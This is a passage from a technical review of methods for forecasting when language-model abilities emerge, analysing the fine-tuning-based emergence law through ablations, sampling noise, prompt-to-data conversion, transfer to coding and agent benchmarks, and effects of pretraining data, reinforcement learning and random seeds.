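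| Three smallest | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.988 | 1.513 |
| Largest | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Two largest | 0.005 | 1.017 | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Three largest | 0.016 | 0.332 | 0.089 | 0.044 |

Removing the three smallest amounts of fine-tuning data triples the size of the smallest remaining set for CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which was enough to make both forecasts fail. Like the earlier failed forecast for CommonsenseQA, they presumably predicted emergence too late. That would put them at about 0.84 nats for CommonsenseQA and 0.32 for CoLA, far below the loss of LLaMA 2 70B.

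CoLA probably depends on the small sets because larger ones move the elbow past even the weakest checkpoint.

On GSM8K and MMLU, however, the forecasts were more accurate without the three smallest amounts of data. Luck may explain part of this, since the scores are too noisy to expect errors as small as 0.005 and 0.001 nats. The heavy weight on the smallest sets may also have hurt the forecasts that included them, if one of those sets happened to give a misleading score.

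MMLU was the only task that needed the large sets. Without the full set and the half sets, the error rose from 0.041 to 1.017 nats, although runs on those sets carry only about 5% of the total weight of the fine-tuning runs. The largest remaining sets had about 3,500 questions. Six checkpoints probably gave too few scores well above chance to determine the slope of the bent line, and an error in the slope also changes the elbow.

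The other three tasks needed little data. With the three largest amounts removed, the largest remaining GSM8K set had fewer than 950 problems, and the forecast was still within 0.016 nats. An eighth of the CoLA training set was also enough. For a new task, a forecaster would not know whether the forecast would stay accurate after every removal, as it did for GSM8K, or would need the smallest sets, as it did for CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

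### The luck of the sample

A few hundred questions drawn at random may include too many on one subject or too many with the same answer. To see how much this mattered, Snell and colleagues fitted the law to just one of their two samples of each fraction at a time, which gave these errors in nats:

| Samples used | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
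| Sample 1 only | 0.006 | 0.244 | 1.557 | 0.179 |
| Sample 2 only | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

A forecaster who drew only sample 1 of the fine-tuning data would have failed on three of the four tasks, while one who drew only sample 2 would have succeeded on all four. The CommonsenseQA error was 1.557 nats with sample 1 and 0.035 nats with sample 2, even though the models, the task and the amounts of data were the same.

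The errors can become so large because extending the curve magnifies any mistake in the small sets. In the invented example, suppose an unusually helpful sample puts the elbow at 500 examples 0.05 nats too high. The forecast for five examples will then be 0.10 nats too high if $\alpha$ is 2, and 0.14 nats too high if $\alpha$ is 1. In a real fit the exponent also has to be estimated, so the same mistake can change it and move the forecast much further.

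The uncertainty intervals did not indicate these failures. Eight forecasts in the two tables missed the actual elbow by more than 0.1 nats, and in each of them at least 95% of the sampled values were more than 0.12 nats from it. In three of the eight, the best fit fell outside its own 90% interval. A forecaster could notice this without knowing the actual elbow, but it is weak evidence of a problem because it also happened in the successful GSM8K forecast.

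More samples would reduce the noise with a moderate amount of extra compute. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples, so averaging two samples removes about 30% of it and averaging four removes half. Using four samples of every fraction would raise the total for the four tasks from 524 fine-tuning runs to 1,016. Adding samples only where they matter most would take less compute. For MMLU, two extra samples of each of the three smallest fractions would add 36 runs to the original 78. These sets are small, so the number of questions processed would rise by only about 16% if every run made the same number of passes through its data.

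More repetition has a precedent in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, where Le Scao and Rush (2021) ran every experiment four times, for a total of 1,892 runs, because training on little data is so noisy. Snell and colleagues suggest using ideas from active learning, which studies how to choose the most informative measurements. A forecaster could start with a few experiments that need little compute, then add runs where the possible curves differ most.

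Extra samples can't remove noise that comes from pretraining, since all the 3B checkpoints come from one training run. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this noise can be large in forecasts of GSM8K accuracy with hints. Their average error was 3.3 percentage points when they averaged over models pretrained from several random starting points, and 10.2 points when they used only the original model at each size. Repeating pretraining takes much more compute than repeating fine-tuning.

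### Treating a prompt as a small data set

Snell and colleagues set the low-data limit $D_0$ to the number of solved examples in the prompt, which was five for MMLU and CoLA, six for GSM8K and seven for CommonsenseQA. The forecasts barely changed as long as $D_0$ stayed below ten times that number.

The effect of $D_0$ on the forecast depends on the exponent $\alpha$. In the invented example, changing $D_0$ from 5 to 10 moves the forecast by 0.007 nats if $\alpha$ is 3, by 0.027 if it is 2 and by 0.105 if it is 1. The small effect in the real experiments therefore suggests that the fitted exponents were well above 1. But the exponent is estimated from the fine-tuned scores, and the ablations show that these can easily be misleading. If a poor sample produced an exponent near 1, the choice of $D_0$ would also affect the forecast substantially.

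A more basic objection is that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and prompting doesn't, so there may be no reason to expect a prompt to lie on the fine-tuning curve. Going from zero to five prompt examples also did not move the MMLU elbow, so it seems wrong to treat those examples as a small amount of fine-tuning data, which does move it.

The result with zero and five examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because finding no difference is consistent both with the invented law when its exponent $\alpha$ is high and with prompts having no effect on the curve. If $\alpha$ is 2, the law puts the elbows for one example and for five only 0.026 nats apart, which would be hard to detect in noisy scores. If $\alpha$ is 1, they are 0.24 nats apart, and the experiment should have shown a difference.

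The best reply to the point about weights is mathematical. Language models of this kind consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer collects information from earlier tokens and passes it to a small feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for a token in the question when there is no prompt, and $a'$ its output when there is one. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that removing the prompt and changing the weights by

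$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^{2}}$$

gives the same result, because

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a' - a) = Wa'$$

The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA correction. Rank-1 LoRA moved the MMLU elbow about as far as full fine-tuning did, so a change this simple could still matter. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the same rank-1 form in a more general setting.

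This shows that a prompt can have the same effect as a change in the weights, but that isn't enough to support the forecast. The equivalent change is different for each token of each question, whereas fine-tuning makes one change for all questions. The equation also holds for any prompt, including irrelevant text, and even for an untrained network, so it can't show that five solved examples teach a model as much as fine-tuning on the same five. Dherin and colleagues do find an exact match with a step of gradient descent, the method used in fine-tuning, but only for a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights.

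Experiments that directly compare prompting with fine-tuning give very different estimates of how many fine-tuning examples match one prompt example. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in a prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), GPT-2 models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the same five examples gave accuracy more than 30 points higher as fine-tuning data than as a prompt. So one prompt example matched over a thousand fine-tuning examples in the first experiment and apparently less than one in the second. If the first ratio applied to the invented law, a three-example prompt would correspond to 5,000 fine-tuning examples on the curve, and the forecast would rise from 1.81 to 2.53 nats. The most relevant model for setting $D_0$ is one at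 the few-shot elbow, which is only beginning to do the task from a prompt, and its ratio could differ from both.

Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, either with a plain classifier on top or with each question written as a prompt with a missing word. They then calculated how many more training examples the classifier needed to reach the same accuracy as the prompted model. It needed about 3,500 more on MNLI and 280 more on RTE, although both test whether one statement follows from another. On Word in Context, it needed 424 fewer. These figures are related to $D_0$ but can't be used as values of it, because the prompts contained no solved examples. They do suggest that how much a prompt helps depends heavily on the task, while Snell and colleagues use the same rule for every task.

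Ghosh and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement among earlier studies of prompting and fine-tuning to unfair comparisons, such as different model sizes, unequal numbers of examples, or fine-tuning that stopped after one to five passes. In their experiments with artificial languages, they chose the best settings for each method. When a model had only partly learned a language, it gave high probability to similar strings under both methods, but these preferences diverged as it learned the language better. The early similarity is mildly encouraging for the emergence law, which needs the two methods to be comparable only where there is little data. However, similar preferences between strings do not show that five examples are equally useful in both methods.

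For forecasting, $D_0$ is best treated as a setting that has worked on four tasks. A developer could test it by choosing several abilities that have already emerged in a model family and finding the value of $D_0$ that puts each few-shot elbow on the fitted curve. The rule would be fairly safe for that family if all the values were small, but if some were in the hundreds, forecasts for new abilities would need much wider intervals. Hints avoid this issue because a hint level of zero is the original benchmark, so no conversion between prompting and training is needed.

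### Where the examples come from

The method also needs suitable data for the task. Because MMLU lacks a training set, training on its test questions is a reasonable way to check a forecasting method, but the test is then no longer a valid measure of the fine-tuned models' abilities.

For a new ability, a few hundred good examples might not be enough. The researchers held out 10% of their training data to decide when to stop training. With 300 examples, that would leave 270 for training and only 30 for that decision. The forecaster would also need about 1,000 separate questions to score the models with a standard error near 1.4 points. The small sets in the study were random samples from much larger collections, so the researchers could draw a second sample without collecting more data. Someone with only 300 examples would have to collect more to get a second, separate set of that size.

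The kind of example matters as well. For GSM8K, both the fine-tuning data and the prompt contained worked solutions. For CommonsenseQA, the researchers removed the reasoning from the prompt, leaving only the answers. They did not compare worked solutions with bare answers on the same task, but the elbows would probably differ. A worked solution shows the model each step and gives it many tokens to learn from, while a bare answer may be a single letter or number. A weak model trained on bare answers to GSM8K would have to do all the arithmetic before writing its first token, so the elbow might hardly move.

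The law counts each example as one, whether or not it includes a worked solution. This causes little trouble if all the data for a task are of the same kind, because the researchers fit new constants for each task. If the prompt contains worked solutions but the fine-tuning data do not, it makes much less sense to read the curve at the number of prompt examples.

The number of fine-tuning examples can itself be ambiguous. Many problems in the programming benchmark APPS have several correct solutions, and when Snell and colleagues sampled a problem, they included all of its solutions. Suppose that the two elbows in the invented example came from 500 and 7,000 problems with ten solutions each. With $\alpha$ fixed at 2, counting each problem as one example gives a forecast of 1.83 nats for a five-example prompt. Counting each solution instead gives 5,000 and 70,000 examples and a forecast of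 1.65 nats.

If a task has no training set, data from similar tests may work instead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues moved the MMLU threshold by fine-tuning on questions from other multiple-choice tests, and they conclude that it matters more that the data resemble the task than the particular test. When they presented ARC and HellaSwag with lettered options, fine-tuning on the same questions also removed newer models' advantage over older ones.

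Substitute data worked less well on some harder tests. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the newer models' advantage on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but reduced it by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. On the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, fine-tuning on other maths problems reduced the advantage by 33%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the training data were less relevant to MMLU Pro and MATH. When they removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, to match the four-option format, the advantage left after fine-tuning was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They measured the gap between old and new models rather than the emergence shift, but if a difference in the number of options affects that gap, it could also move an elbow.

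For many tasks, suitable data may be expensive or may not exist. *MindForge* describes an attempt to produce such data for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which models write complete programs from scratch. The leading models tested on it fully solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, and there were few suitable environments for training. *MindForge* turns open-source command-line programs into exercises in which the model gets only a working copy of the program and its documentation, without the source code. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempts the exercises, and its attempts are used to train a smaller model.

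A forecaster could use this approach only if some model can already do at least part of the task. Otherwise, people have to write the examples, which may be affordable for a few hundred short questions but not for hundreds of complete programs. For some of the abilities that worry governments most, such as helping to make biological weapons, several hundred correct examples would themselves be dangerous.

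## Whether the forecasts carry over to harder tasks and differently trained models

Snell and colleagues checked their main forecasts on four tasks that were easy by the standards of 2024, using only models from one family trained on the same collection of text. A developer or a government would mostly want forecasts for harder abilities, and would also want them for models whose training data changes from one generation to the next and which get further training before release.

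### Programming problems and LLaMA 2

The researchers chose APPS as a harder task and forecast from the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA 2. With two solved examples in the prompt and one attempt per problem, the 7B and 13B models each solved two of the 5,000 test problems (0.04%), and the 70B model solved eight (0.16%). A working program is hard to write by luck, so the eight successes may reflect a little skill. The researchers still counted all three models as pre-emergence, as they had the GSM8K checkpoints that scored under 3%.

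They fine-tuned each model on the whole training set and on two samples of each of nine fractions, 57 runs in all. The smallest fraction contains about 20 problems, ten times as many as the prompt. On MMLU the smallest set was 176 times the size of the prompt, so the curve is extrapolated over a much shorter range on APPS, at least if the law measures dataset size in problems rather than solutions. The weak point is that the fit uses only three models, the minimum for a bent line, and none has a pretraining loss between 1.675 and 1.5 nats.

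Fine-tuning moved the elbow towards weaker models again, so the emergence shift isn't limited to easy tasks or to models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The law predicted a few-shot elbow at a loss of 1.361 nats, 0.139 below the 70B model's loss. The 90% interval is 1.324 to 1.386 nats by sampling and 1.285 to 1.393 by the bootstrap.

### From loss to parameter count

To make a loss of 1.361 nats easier to interpret, Snell and colleagues converted it to a model size. They fitted the three constants of the scaling law for a fixed amount of text to the four LLaMA 2 losses they had read off Meta's chart. The fitted curve reaches 1.361 nats at about 325 billion parameters, with a sampling interval of 244 to 509 billion and a bootstrap interval of 225 to 830 billion. A 325B model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens would take about 4.6 times the compute of the 70B model, which is slightly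 further ahead than the method reached on any task where the answer was known.

Four losses hardly constrain the floor $L_\infty$, so the conversion adds uncertainty that neither interval includes. The table shows the results of fixing the floor at three different values and fitting the other two constants by least squares.

| Assumed floor (nats) | Largest miss on the four losses (nats) | Size at which the loss reaches 1.361 |
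|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | about 300B |
| 1.0 | 0.005 | about 470B |
| 1.2 | 0.007 | about 800B |

All four losses are multiples of 0.025, which suggests that the chart can't be read more precisely than to about 0.01. All three curves therefore fit the chart, but for the same forecast loss they place emergence anywhere from 300 to 800 billion parameters. The published figure of 325 billion is near the low end of that range.

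No one can check the forecast, because Meta never trained a larger LLaMA 2. Its later Llama 3.1 has a version with 405 billion parameters, a size inside both intervals, but that model's score on APPS can't confirm or refute a forecast about a scaled-up LLaMA 2. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens of a different mixture of text, with a different tokenizer. The extra text lets a model of a given size reach a lower loss, the new tokenizer changes what a nat per token measures, and the new mixture can move the elbow. Snell and colleagues mention reports that Meta had not optimized LLaMA 2's training text for code, so a mixture with more code would probably make the ability appear in smaller models.

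### Software agents

SWE-bench is closer to the work people now give to language models, and leading models do well enough on it that researchers could use it to check forecasts. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, applies the method to SWE-bench by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on varying amounts of data and fitting an emergence law to the results. Fine-tuned models resolved up to 44% of issues, against 5% for the untuned baseline. The fitted curve had an $R^2$ of 0.95 and a typical error of 2.22 for Llama, and 0.99 and 1.02 for Qwen.

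A baseline of 5% casts doubt on whether the models were pre-emergence. A random edit to a large software project almost never fixes the fault, so chance performance is close to zero. At 5%, a model's performance has probably already started to rise with scale, which makes ordinary extrapolation possible.

The fit statistics are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they measure how closely a curve matches the scores of the fine-tuned models. The abstract names no larger model whose prompted score tested the forecast. It also names only one model from each family, which is too few to locate an elbow. A curve fitted to one model can describe how its score grows with more fine-tuning data, but not how strong the next model would have to be for the ability to emerge.

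*Skywork-SWE* (2025) gives a larger example of that kind of curve. It trained a 32B model on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent working on a software issue. The model resolved 6.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without this training, 20.8% after training on 1,000 trajectories, and 38.0% after 8,000. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a far larger model, scored 38.8%.

Snell and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning, which their method relies on, might help less on tasks that combine many skills. An agent, for example, has to read code, run tests and recover from mistakes. In this result, fine-tuning evidently helps a great deal on SWE-bench. Fine-tuning could therefore plausibly shift the point of emergence on agent tasks, but the 32B model can't demonstrate this because it started above zero.

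There may also be no sharp elbow to forecast. In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) treat as open whether language models show true emergence in this field. If scores on software tasks rise gradually from very small models upwards, the location of a fitted elbow will depend on which models the forecaster includes. A convincing test would start with several models from one family that resolve almost no issues when prompted. The forecaster would fine-tune them on several amounts of data, publish the predicted few-shot elbow, and only then test the family's larger models.

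### Comparing two collections of training text

Snell and colleagues also tried using the method to choose between training datasets by comparing the two OpenLLaMA series. V1 was trained on RedPajama alone, while V2's training data also included the web collection RefinedWeb and the code collection StarCoder. The researchers measured both series' loss on C4 and made separate MMLU forecasts from each series' 3B checkpoints.

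| Series | Forecast elbow (C4 nats) | Actual elbow (C4 nats) | 90% interval, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 2.254 | 2.226 | 2.207 to 2.261 |
| V2 | 2.311 | 2.318 | 2.264 to 2.320 |

The law correctly predicted that V2 would emerge first, meaning at a higher loss, but it underestimated the gap between the series, predicting 0.057 nats when the actual gap was 0.092. The two sampling intervals narrowly avoid overlapping, while the bootstrap intervals overlap by 0.001 nats.

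Choosing between datasets requires forecasts more accurate than the usual threshold of 0.1 nats. The true gap here was 0.092 nats, so two forecasts could each be within 0.1 nats of the right answer and still put the datasets in the wrong order. The errors were small enough to get the order right, but chance alone would do so half the time, and the researchers made this comparison for only one pair of datasets on one task. V2 also emerged earlier on CommonsenseQA when prompted, but they made no forecast for that task.

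Before choosing V2, a developer would also need to know how much compute a model needs to reach a given C4 loss on each dataset. An elbow at a higher loss helps only if reaching that loss doesn't take more compute on the new text. Suppose that dataset X gives an elbow at 2.30 nats and dataset Y at 2.25, but that a model needs twice as much compute to reach 2.30 on X as to reach 2.25 on Y. The ability would then appear sooner on Y. The developer can estimate these compute requirements from small models too, since loss falls predictably with compute, but has to combine an emergence law with an ordinary scaling law for each dataset.

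### Practice material in the pretraining text

The differences between V1 and V2 are small compared with the changes developers have made since. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided their 56 base models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. To measure the difference between the groups at equal compute, they added a constant to their bent line for the newer models only. The newer models' average advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data, the advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

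Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 because reports on new models began around then to describe practices that resemble preparation for the tests. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instructions and answers into the pretraining text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose the mixture of text partly by trying out candidates and comparing benchmark scores, which favours test-like material even if nobody adds any on purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all of this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from cheating, which would mean training on the test questions themselves.

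To test whether training on task data could explain the gap between newer and older models, they fine-tuned copies of older models on such data for one pass and compared them with the originals. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than newer models outperform older ones, as one would expect if only some newer models had been trained on task data. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the copies' lead.

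On GSM8K, fine-tuning on 600,000 maths problems could have hidden a real difference between the two groups, because that much training may let a badly prepared model catch up with a better one. But the fine-tuned models hadn't all reached the same score. Accuracy still rose with compute in both groups, along nearly the same line. If the newer models had learned much more mathematics per unit of compute, they should have kept some of their lead.

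For an emergence forecast, practice material in pretraining acts like fine-tuning that the developer has done in advance. Take the invented law again, with $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.80$. For a model that has never practised the task, a five-example prompt gives an elbow at 1.83 nats. Now suppose that the next model's pretraining text contains material worth 500 fine-tuning examples. When someone prompts that model, its elbow will be near

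$$E(505) = 0.01 \times (\ln 505)^2 + 1.80 \approx 2.19$$

A model with a loss of 1.95 nats would then already have the ability, although the forecast put the threshold at 1.83. The true relation is probably looser, because examples scattered through a trillion tokens may teach less than the same examples in a concentrated fine-tuning run. Still, if developers add practice material after the forecaster has finished, the ability will clearly emerge earlier than predicted, which is the more dangerous error for a safety forecast.

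The maths data that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for fine-tuning amounts to about 200 million tokens, or 0.02% of a trillion-token pretraining run. Mixing it into pretraining would barely change the pretraining loss, which is averaged over the whole text, but it could move the elbow a long way, as fine-tuning on task data did in the older models.

It also matters when the material appears during pretraining. If it is spread evenly through the text, each checkpoint has trained on it in proportion to how far pretraining has progressed, and the forecaster's small models reflect the developer's mixture. If the developer saves it for the end, the checkpoints before then have trained on none of it, which would make them poor stand-ins for the finished model. Snell and colleagues cite work by Blakeney and colleagues in which extra domain-specific data at the end of pretraining raised scores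 even on emergent tasks.

### Which future model the forecast is about

The forecast therefore gives the loss at which a larger model will do the task from a prompt, provided that its developer trains it as the small models were trained and does nothing else to prepare it. Snell and colleagues acknowledge part of this condition. They used models that differ only in size and amount of training text, and they don't know whether the law would transfer to other architectures or to models that learn by imitating a larger model (distillation).

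Few of the models that people use meet the condition. After pretraining, developers apply post-training, which usually combines fine-tuning on worked examples with reinforcement learning. *SWE-RL* shows how much this stage can add. It trained Llama 3 with reinforcement learning on records of software development, and the resulting 70B model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The model also improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding, while a version given ordinary supervised fine-tuning got worse on them on average. Pretraining loss can't predict this difference, because it is measured before either kind of post-training.

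A forecaster could respond by predicting how well future models will do after training on the task. In the invented example, with a floor of 25% and a slope of 50 points per nat, the strongest current model (1.95 nats) scores about 37% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. A model at 1.85 nats should score about 42% after the same fine-tuning. This prediction doesn't require extending the curve to five examples or treating a prompt as a small training set. Current models already score above the floor, so the problem resembles test A from the first section, where extrapolation works fairly well. However, the forecaster no longer gets a date for when a prompt alone will be enough.

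### Comparing models after equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) give evidence in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that scores are also more orderly after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters, separately on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark before and after fine-tuning.

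Kendall's tau measures how well the model rankings on two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The largest changes were on benchmarks that had seemed to measure something unusual. For example, rankings on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had an average tau of only 0.23 with the other benchmarks before fine-tuning and 0.74 after it.

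After fine-tuning, one underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across all models and 93% within a single model family. If a model's score on a task depends mostly on its general ability and its preparation for that task, then equally prepared models should differ mainly in general ability. Pretraining loss seems to be a reasonable measure of that ability. Among base models, Zhang and colleagues found that perplexity (the exponential of the loss) before fine-tuning predicted performance after fine-tuning.

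This supports the premise that models with equal loss perform alike after the same fine-tuning. But the benchmarks leave out many cases that matter for emergence. The study includes only two of the nine available tests on which models write out their answers, because such tests take a lot of compute and are too hard for the smallest models. The researchers also dropped six multiple-choice tests on which fine-tuning had gone wrong, for instance by failing to help more than a fifth of the models. The remaining 24 are mostly tasks on which fine-tuning works well.

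The relation may also be weaker among models of the same size. When models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, almost any measure of strength will order them roughly correctly. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* that perplexity tracks performance well across scales, but that its value for choosing between equally large models was unclear. The experiments with long pretraining and weight decay described earlier give reason to doubt its value there. This is a smaller problem for a forecaster comparing a 3B model with a 13B model than for a developer choosing between two 3B models.

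### Pretraining loss and reinforcement learning

Modern post-training includes reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning on worked examples, so a forecast for deployed models has to account for both. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how the two stages are connected in chess, where they could control the training data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

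Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they found that the share of puzzles solved roughly followed

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$L$ is pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute, fixed at $10^{20}$ FLOPs. The function $f$ gives the score at $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. For example, a model with an $f$ of 40% and a $g$ of 6 points should solve 40% of the puzzles after $10^{20}$ FLOPs of reinforcement learning and 34% after $10^{19}$.

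Loss predicted the score better as reinforcement learning went on. The magnitude of the rank correlation between them rose from 0.93 at $10^{16}$ FLOPs of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at $10^{20}$. Scores before reinforcement learning followed the loss less closely. The fine-tuning study is consistent with this, since training on the task seems to remove differences in preparation that obscure the relationship between loss and performance. The rate of improvement $g$ depended mostly on the number of pretraining tokens and less on model size.

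As a check outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1B language model on mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and trained each with the same reinforcement learning on maths problems. Again, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher afterwards. But the checkpoints all come from one model, so loss falls as the token count rises, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

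The law covers tasks that models can already partly do. The researchers fitted it to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. The hardest puzzles most closely resemble a pre-emergence task, but the researchers left them out of their overall scores because their models rarely solved any. They also observed that weakly pretrained models made only limited gains from reinforcement learning.

There is a simple reason to expect trouble in that region, which is that a model that never succeeds earns no reward. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem once in 2,500 attempts. If it makes 16 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

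$$1 - 0.9996^{16} \approx 0.6\%$$

On puzzles that a model almost never solves, nearly every batch of attempts would contain only failures, so reinforcement learning would have no successes to reinforce. As pretraining improves the model, its success rate could rise enough for reinforcement learning to work, and scores might then climb quickly. Performance after reinforcement learning could therefore have its own threshold, which a smooth law fitted to medium-hard puzzles would miss. Fine-tuning on solved examples first would lower that threshold.

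### Dangerous abilities and today's models

If the ability is dangerous, the fine-tuned scores are informative even without a forecast. In the invented example, the strongest model still fails when prompted, but it scores 37% after fine-tuning on 500 examples and about 57% after 7,000, so anyone with its weights and that much data could have the ability today. A government that looked only at the forecast might miss this and conclude that it had time to prepare.

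This conclusion needs far fewer assumptions than the forecast because it comes from a measurement on a model that exists. An evaluator can then use the law to estimate how little data would be enough, which is about 48 examples for the strongest model described here. The evaluator would compare that number with what a hostile group could plausibly collect or write, and could test it by fine-tuning the model on 50 or 100 examples. The estimate is less reliable if the smallest set in the experiment had 500 examples, because it then relies on the same extrapolation of the curve as the forecast.

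The few-shot elbow still matters for people who can't fine-tune the model, either because the developer keeps the weights private or because they have no examples. Once the model can do the task from a prompt, anyone with ordinary access can use the ability, and the developer has to rely on refusals and monitoring. For a model with downloadable weights, the fine-tuned elbow matters more than the few-shot elbow from the day of release.

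Even a fine-tuned score may understate what a determined group could achieve. Supervised fine-tuning requires solved examples, while reinforcement learning can use problems whose answers a program can check. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes made correct moves on hard puzzles more likely, even when the fine-tuned model had given them a probability below 5%. It also made wrong moves more likely on many such puzzles, so it doesn't guarantee success. But where answers are easy to check, as in much of computer security, an evaluator who tries only supervised fine-tuning could miss an ability within reach.

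### Chance in pretraining

Two training runs with the same data and recipe can end differently if they use different seeds. The seed is a number that determines a model's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the text. Besides the small addition models described earlier, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* includes an experiment on MMLU with real language models, which bears on whether loss captures everything that matters for the forecasts.

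Pretraining a language model dozens of times would take too much compute, so the researchers approximated it using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, then continued pretraining on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random weights each time.

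When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers. When the share was above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. At 10%, models trained with the same data and settings split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or above. The split also appeared when the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain it. The distribution of training loss across the same 80 models had a single smooth peak, so a forecaster couldn't have used training loss to tell which models could answer the questions.

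The experiment exaggerates the problem in some respects. Replacing the last layers of a finished model is a drastic way to imitate a new seed, and the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format. Larger size also helped, since the 1.5B version reliably reached chance or better at the 10% mixture that split the smaller models. The OpenLLaMA results are also reassuring, because the three model sizes were trained separately but scored similarly at the same loss.

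*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* suggests why an ability can depend on luck when the average loss does not. In its Pythia models, the same ability appeared at different training steps for different seeds, although larger models acquired it earlier on average. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) from the checkpoint just after an ability appeared into the one just before, they recovered most of the difference in performance. The earlier checkpoint therefore lacked the ability mainly because it lacked a few specific patterns. Learning these patterns greatly improves performance on one narrow task but barely changes the average loss over all text, so two runs can have the same loss while only one has the patterns.

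Larger models acquire a given ability more reliably, but a forecast is always about models near the threshold, where training runs still differ. Suppose that at a certain loss, 60% of runs can do a task and score 45%, while the rest stay at a chance level of 25%. The average score is 37%, which no run achieves. A bent line fitted to the average would put this loss past the elbow, which would be wrong for the 40% of runs still at chance.

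Forecasters can reduce the effect of the random seed on their small-model results by pretraining several models, at considerable expense, but a developer normally trains its largest model only once. For an ability that varies this much between seeds, a forecast could at best give the probability that a single run will have it at a given loss. The emergence law doesn't give that probability, because its intervals describe uncertainty about one fixed elbow.

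## Other ways to forecast from models that still fail

Fine-tuning is one way to get informative scores from models that would otherwise stay at chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe a general method that covers fine-tuning and several alternatives. The forecaster chooses a kind of help that can be given in varying amounts, such as fine-tuning examples, part of a worked solution, or extra attempts. The forecaster then measures accuracy at many combinations of model strength and help, fits one formula to all the scores, and uses it to predict the accuracy of a stronger model with no help.

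For hints, the formula is the floored sigmoid given earlier with one more term:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\ \ell + (u - \ell)\,\sigma(\beta C + \delta H + \gamma)\big)$$

$C$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and $H$ is the hint level, which is zero for the original test. The formula treats hints and compute as interchangeable at a fixed rate. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 6. A hint of 0.5 then adds 3 inside the sigmoid, as does multiplying compute by $10^{1.5}$, or about 32. A model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOPs and given that hint would score as well as one trained with $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and given no hint.

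Forecasting with hints still requires extrapolation. Weak models score above the floor only with large hints, but the forecast is for a strong model with no hints, so it depends on the exchange rate holding across that whole range. The emergence law relies in the same way on its curve holding between hundreds of examples and five.

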